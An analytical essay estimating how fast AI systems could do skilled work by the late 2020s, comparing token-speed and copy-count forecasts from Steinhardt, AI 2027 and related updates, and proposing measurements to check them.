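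A million tokens for eight hours of work is about the same rate as 20,000 tokens for a ten-minute problem. In the high case, the token count is 70 percent lower, the largest reduction that GPT-6 Astra's reported efficiency could imply. In the low case, longer reasoning and failed attempts triple the count.

In the central case, the person finishes in eight and a half hours and the AI system in 58 minutes. The outer columns are less likely because every input would have to shift the result in the same direction. For a project lasting weeks, the gain in calendar time could be larger, since a model can run 168 hours a week while an employee works about 40. That could multiply the ratio by up to 4.2, but only if the tests and experiments also continue at night and no step needs a person's approval.

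The next table starts from the central case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Speed ratio with its low-case value | Speed ratio with its high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Shared waiting | 4.1 | 14.8 |
| Present stream speed | 3.8 | 13.6 |
| Tokens for the job | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Hardware gain | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Software gain | 7.1 | 10.0 |

The forecast depends most on waiting time, and almost as much on the choice of service. With half an hour of waiting, even a model that generated tokens instantly would be only 17 times as fast as the person. Three years of better hardware and software matter less than I expected. The central inputs give a ratio of 4.5 without those gains, and progress until the end of 2029 only about doubles it.

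The number of copies that could run at once needs a separate estimate. The world's AI chips have enough memory bandwidth to run about 52 million streams of a model like Llama 405B with long contexts, each at 42 tokens per second. If bandwidth grows by a factor of 1.7, 2.5 or 4.1 a year, the limit after three years is about 260 million, 810 million or 3.6 billion streams. At about 500 tokens per second each, only about one in 38 of those streams could run, or 21 million in the central case. These are upper limits on supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* points out that demand for tokens is much harder to forecast, so there may be no useful work for many of these streams.

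### Steinhardt's GPT-2030

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) expected a hypothetical language model of 2030 to work five times as fast as a person, and gave a 50 percent chance that the right figure was between 0.5 and 20 times. He measured stream speed, dividing the words a model generates per minute by 380, his estimate of how many words a person thinks per minute.

The figure of about 380 words per minute comes from research on inner speech, which suggests that people think in flashes of a few words. Written out as full sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words per minute. Steinhardt chose the lower figure because it is close to how fast people read (about 300) and understand sped-up speech (about 400). At four tokens for every three words, 380 words per minute is about 500 tokens per minute, or 8.3 per second.

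In April 2023, GPT-4 generated 493 tokens per minute and GPT-3.5 Turbo generated 1,641. A colleague of Steinhardt's measured this by asking the models to count upwards and fitting a line to the times, which separated the fixed delay from the generation speed. Steinhardt then spent more than ten hours on data about model sizes and chips, but remained very uncertain whether larger models would slow generation more than better hardware would speed it up. He settled on a forecast of five times human speed because he thought users would gain little from anything faster.

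His central forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, which is 42 tokens per second. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed that by 2026, running at 6.5 times his human rate on the Standard service and up to 90 times on Ultrafast, well above the top of his range. But the result depends heavily on the human rate used. Measured against 4,200 words per minute, Standard runs at 0.6 times human speed and Ultrafast at eight times.

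Steinhardt also expected that a company could reach 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens per second, by paying five times as much per operation. He used his rule for chips that never wait, in which a stream becomes k² times as fast when total output falls by a factor of k. Ultrafast is not far below the speed he expected, but OpenAI's customers get much less speed for their money than they would under the rule.

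### How 1.8 million years of work fit into 2.4 months

The most quoted figure in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* measures total work. A company that has just trained a model owns or rents a great many chips, and Steinhardt asked how much thinking the same amount of computation would buy:

- Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10^11. The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10^11 passes.
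- A person who thought 500 tokens per minute without stopping would get through 263 million tokens a year, so these passes equal about 3,400 years of thinking.
- A training run in 2030 might use 10^28 operations, about 33,000 times as many. If model size and training text both grow with the square root of computation, the number of affordable passes grows by a factor of 180.
- GPT-3 was about four times too large for its training budget. Correcting for this gives another factor of four, for a total of 2.5 million years.

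Steinhardt then lowered the factor of 180 to about 100, mainly because developers may run out of good text. His final estimate was 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. His stated factors multiply to 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range.

The 2.4 months is one year divided by five. It assumes that the company can run 1.8 million copies at once, each at five times human speed, which takes enough chips to repeat the whole training run in 2.4 months. Elsewhere in the post, Steinhardt allows for a training run of up to 1.2 years and gets 1.5 million copies at human speed. Speeding up each copy doesn't raise the chips' total output, so the same chips could run only 300,000 copies at five times human speed and would need 1.2 years to do the work.

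The post makes a larger mistake when it applies Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed. It claims that the company could run a fifth as many copies at 125 times human speed, so that 360,000 agents would each complete a year of work in three days. Under the rule, making copies run 25 times as fast divides their number by 125. That leaves 14,400 copies, which would complete 14,400 years of work in three days, one twenty-fifth of what the post claims.

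rosehadshar (2024), in *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, tried to make the figure easier to grasp. Doing that much work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people, compared with some 30 million software engineers in the world and a German labour force of 44 million. This counts a year of work as 8,760 hours, because the model never rests, while a person works 2,000 hours a year, or 400 in 2.4 months. If a year of work means an ordinary working year, nine million people are enough.

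Both versions assume that a model needs one token for each token a person would think. At Steinhardt's rate, a person thinks 240,000 tokens in eight hours. My central case allows the model a million tokens for the same eight-hour job, about four times as many, which by coincidence nearly cancels the difference between the two kinds of year. At a million tokens per job and 250 jobs a year, Steinhardt's total number of tokens would cover about 1.9 million ordinary working years. The number of years is still a poor guide to results because, as a commenter pointed out, more working time may not bring proportionally more scientific breakthroughs.

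Steinhardt named three limits: the model would be worse than people at some tasks, experiments would take time and money, and the model would need correction after doing several days' worth of human work. The need for correction has a large effect at high speeds. Suppose the model can do three eight-hour days of work before a person has to spend an hour checking it. At five times human speed, it works for 4.8 hours between checks, and its overall speed falls only to 4.1 times human speed. At 125 times, it works for under 12 minutes and then waits an hour, so its overall speed falls to about 20 times human speed.

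### Speeds and copies in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its own research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. By September, it runs 300,000 copies of a successor at about 50 times human thinking speed, so a year of human thinking takes them about a week.

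The scenario sets human thinking speed at 10 words per second, 1.6 times Steinhardt's figure. The same stream therefore gets a lower multiple in *AI 2027* than in his post. Converting everything to tokens per second makes the forecasts comparable:

| Forecast | Date | Multiple of human thinking speed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, normal speed | 2030 | 5 | 42 |
| Steinhardt, paying more for speed | 2030 | 125 | 1,040 |
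| *AI 2027* | March 2027 | 30 | 400 |
| *AI 2027* | September 2027 | 50 | 670 |
| *Compute Forecast* | Early 2027 | 17 | 230 |
| *Compute Forecast* | Late 2027 | 32 | 430 |
| My central estimate | End of 2029 | 45 or 72 | 600 |

My estimate has two multiples because it is 45 times the human rate in *AI 2027* and 72 times Steinhardt's.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the hardware calculation behind the scenario. The leading company uses 6 percent of its computing capacity to run AI researchers, with 300,000 copies at the start of 2027 and 600,000 at the end. Dean keeps the share at 6 percent because additional AI researchers would lack chips for their experiments. His summary gives higher figures for the end of 2027, with a million copies running at 50 times human speed, which is 2.6 times the total output in his table.

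The calculation is for a hypothetical new inference chip with 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB/s of bandwidth, built from as much silicon as 60 H100s. A model with 10 trillion weights takes 5 TB at 4 bits each, which leaves about 11 TB for contexts after a reserve. Dean fits 440 contexts of 20,000 tokens into that. To generate one token for every copy, the chip has to read the weights and all the contexts, about 16 TB in total, so each copy gets 720 / 16 = 45 tokens per second. With 1,000 chips, 440,000 copies can run at that speed.

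At the other extreme, ten chips share one model and serve only ten streams. They read 5.3 TB per token at 7,200 TB/s, which gives about 1,350 tokens per second, but 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies. Dean's table is based on a compromise between the two extremes.

Two assumptions make these numbers optimistic. Dean's model has 250 layers and a width of 50,000, so at 4 bits the full KV cache for 20,000 tokens would take 250 GB, but he allows only 25 GB per context. The model would need to shrink the cache about tenfold, which is plausible because DeepSeek's method does roughly that. He also leaves out synchronization delays. Three synchronizations per layer at 1.5 microseconds each would add 1.1 milliseconds per token, slowing the fastest arrangement from 1,350 tokens per second to about 540. The same delay would slow an arrangement running at 230 tokens per second only to about 180.

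Some of these forecasts have already come true. The scenario reaches 670 tokens per second in September 2027, but OpenAI's Ultrafast already offered up to 750 in August 2026, though only to a few customers. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, at 21.5 TB/s, slightly exceeds the 19.2 TB/s that Dean expected from a leading GPU in 2027. He also expected AI chips equivalent to 18 million H100s to exist by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI counted just over 15 million. There is less evidence on the number of copies. An Anthropic platform has run about 30,000 agents at once, but their speed and context sizes may have been quite different from the scenario's.

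### From faster thinking to faster progress

*AI 2027* assumes that research speeds up less than thinking does. In its scenario, labour equal to 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times normal speed makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast in March 2027. By June, the algorithms improve ten times as fast, but overall AI progress speeds up only about five times, because half of it normally comes from additional chips, which still arrive at the usual rate.

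By September, the algorithms improve 50 times as fast, up from 4 times in March. Over the same period, the speed of each copy rises by a factor of only 1.7 and the number of copies by 1.5, which can't explain most of the increase. The main reason is that the new model is better than any person at choosing and designing experiments. The forecast therefore depends much more on the quality of the research than on the speed of each copy.

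The scenario also departs most from my calculation here, because my calculation treats waiting for experiments as a firm limit. In Dean's figures, the chips available for experiments grow about 14-fold between 2026 and the third quarter of 2027. To make a year of progress at the 2026 rate in a week, a company would still need each chip-hour of experiments to yield about 3.6 times as much progress. Better choices of experiment might achieve that, but some experiments are long training runs, and the company couldn't wait months for their results.

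### How the authors have revised the dates

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, though the average over individual predictions was 75 percent. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, while a standard programming benchmark and the company valuations were behind it. The grades did not cover thinking speed or the number of AI copies.

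The scenario reaches full automation of coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence in December 2027, after 32 months. At 65 percent of that pace, they would take 32 and 49 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in chips and staff and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government intervention slows them down.

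The August update also contains a new kind of speed forecast, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. One of its three forecasters put the present uplift at 2 and expected the part above 1 to double every five months until the uplift reached 20, his estimate for an automated coder. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

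The forecast date depends heavily on the starting point. An Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 found an average uplift of 4, and the update derives a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. With these two numbers, the date moves to about May 2027. It moves to 2030 if the present uplift is 1.04, the forecaster's lower bound, and doubles every five months.

Uplift is closer to task time than to stream speed, so any step the AI can't shorten limits it. An uplift of 20 means a programmer's eight-hour day of work, including tests and decisions, takes 24 minutes. In my central case, the waiting alone takes half an hour. The best field evidence also suggests a lower starting point. A study by He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output per developer by 1.46, and one by Demirer and colleagues found 30 percent more releases. Neither study looked only at AI companies, where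 the uplift may be higher.

The same group, AI Futures Project, keeps revising its forecasts. Its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, which recommends a course of action, assumes superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not step in. In November, the group published another update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic's description includes many copies running at high speed and implies that AI could do virtually all AI research and development. But "high speed" is too vague to use in the calculation without a number and a task.

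### Why progress could look sudden

Even gradual improvement might look sudden. A commenter replying to Erdil's argument about clock speeds claimed that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Computers were much faster at arithmetic when they could do nothing else, and today's models write text much faster than any author. If this pattern holds for research, the first AI able to do a scientist's work would also do it many times faster, with hardly any period when the two were about equal.

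Erdil replied that the pattern comes from how people choose the examples. They credit a machine with a task only once it beats the best people in a normal amount of time, and they count a slower success as a failure. When Go programs played like good amateurs, nobody announced that AI could play Go at a superhuman level but needed vastly more time per move. The objection that extra time helped chess players more than early chess programs does not apply here, because Erdil gave the extra time only to the program.

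Erdil accepted a weaker version of the claim: the computation a program needs to match the best people can fall steeply, so the program may go quickly from much slower than people to much faster. He did not think this had much to do with the serial speed of AI. The central estimate for stream speed supports him, since it rises only threefold in three years. At that rate, a system that starts ten times slower than a person would need almost 13 years to become ten times faster.

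Reliability can change the ratio much faster. Suppose a problem takes a person an hour and a model six minutes per attempt. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the model needs ten hours on average and is ten times slower. If a new version succeeds half the time, it needs 12 minutes on average and is five times faster than the person, although it generates tokens no faster than before. This assumes independent attempts and a quick way to recognize a correct answer. I think the suddenness argument is right about such tasks, but the speedup comes from better answers, and the argument doesn't show that AI will be much faster at everything it learns to do.

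### Readings that would show a forecast running early or late

The next table gives four measurements that would test the estimate at the end of 2028. The thresholds are again my own.

| Reading | Central case | Running early | Running late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream speed of a leading model in fast mode | 415 tokens per second | Above 1,500 | Below 200 |
| Tokens for an eight-hour job | 1 million | Below 300,000 | Above 3 million |
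| Delay per synchronization, more than 16 chips | 1.5 microseconds | 0.2 microseconds | About 10 microseconds |
| Whole-job speed ratio against skilled people | 7 | Above 17 | Below 4.5 |

A useful measure of stream speed is the median for a leading model on general sale, at a stated context length. A record set by a small model running alone on a rack is weak evidence about frontier models. Stream speed may already be ahead of the central case's forecast of about 430 tokens per second at the end of 2028. If GPT-6.1 Sol's Standard service is as fast as its predecessor's, its Ultrafast version runs at up to about that speed. A median well below that maximum would weaken this evidence.

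Token counts should be compared on a fixed set of jobs, because developers often use more efficient reasoning to attempt harder problems. The counts should include failed attempts, because a model that needs half as many tokens per attempt as its predecessor but succeeds half as often still uses the same number of tokens per completed job.

Companies rarely publish synchronization delays, but anyone can estimate them from stream speeds on two system sizes. If a token takes T₁ seconds on n₁ chips and T₂ on n₂, and reading time shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, then

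delay per token = (n₂ × T₂ − n₁ × T₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

Davies and colleagues calculated that Llama 405B would generate 290 tokens per second on 32 chips and 776 on 128. If the rest of the time per token shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, these speeds imply a fixed 0.57 milliseconds per token. Dividing that by the 378 synchronizations in each pass gives 1.5 microseconds, the value they had assumed for each one. With speeds measured on a real system, the result would also include software overhead, which slows a stream just as much.

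Whole-job time is the most informative measure and the hardest to get. Somebody has to give skilled people and an AI system the same jobs, hold both to the same standard, and time each job until the work is accepted, including tests and review. AI Futures Project follows other indicators, including revenue, coding uplift and the length of programming tasks that models can complete. Revenue and task length can both rise while each job takes as long as before, but a whole-job ratio above 17 would be possible only if organizations had also cut the half hour of waiting.
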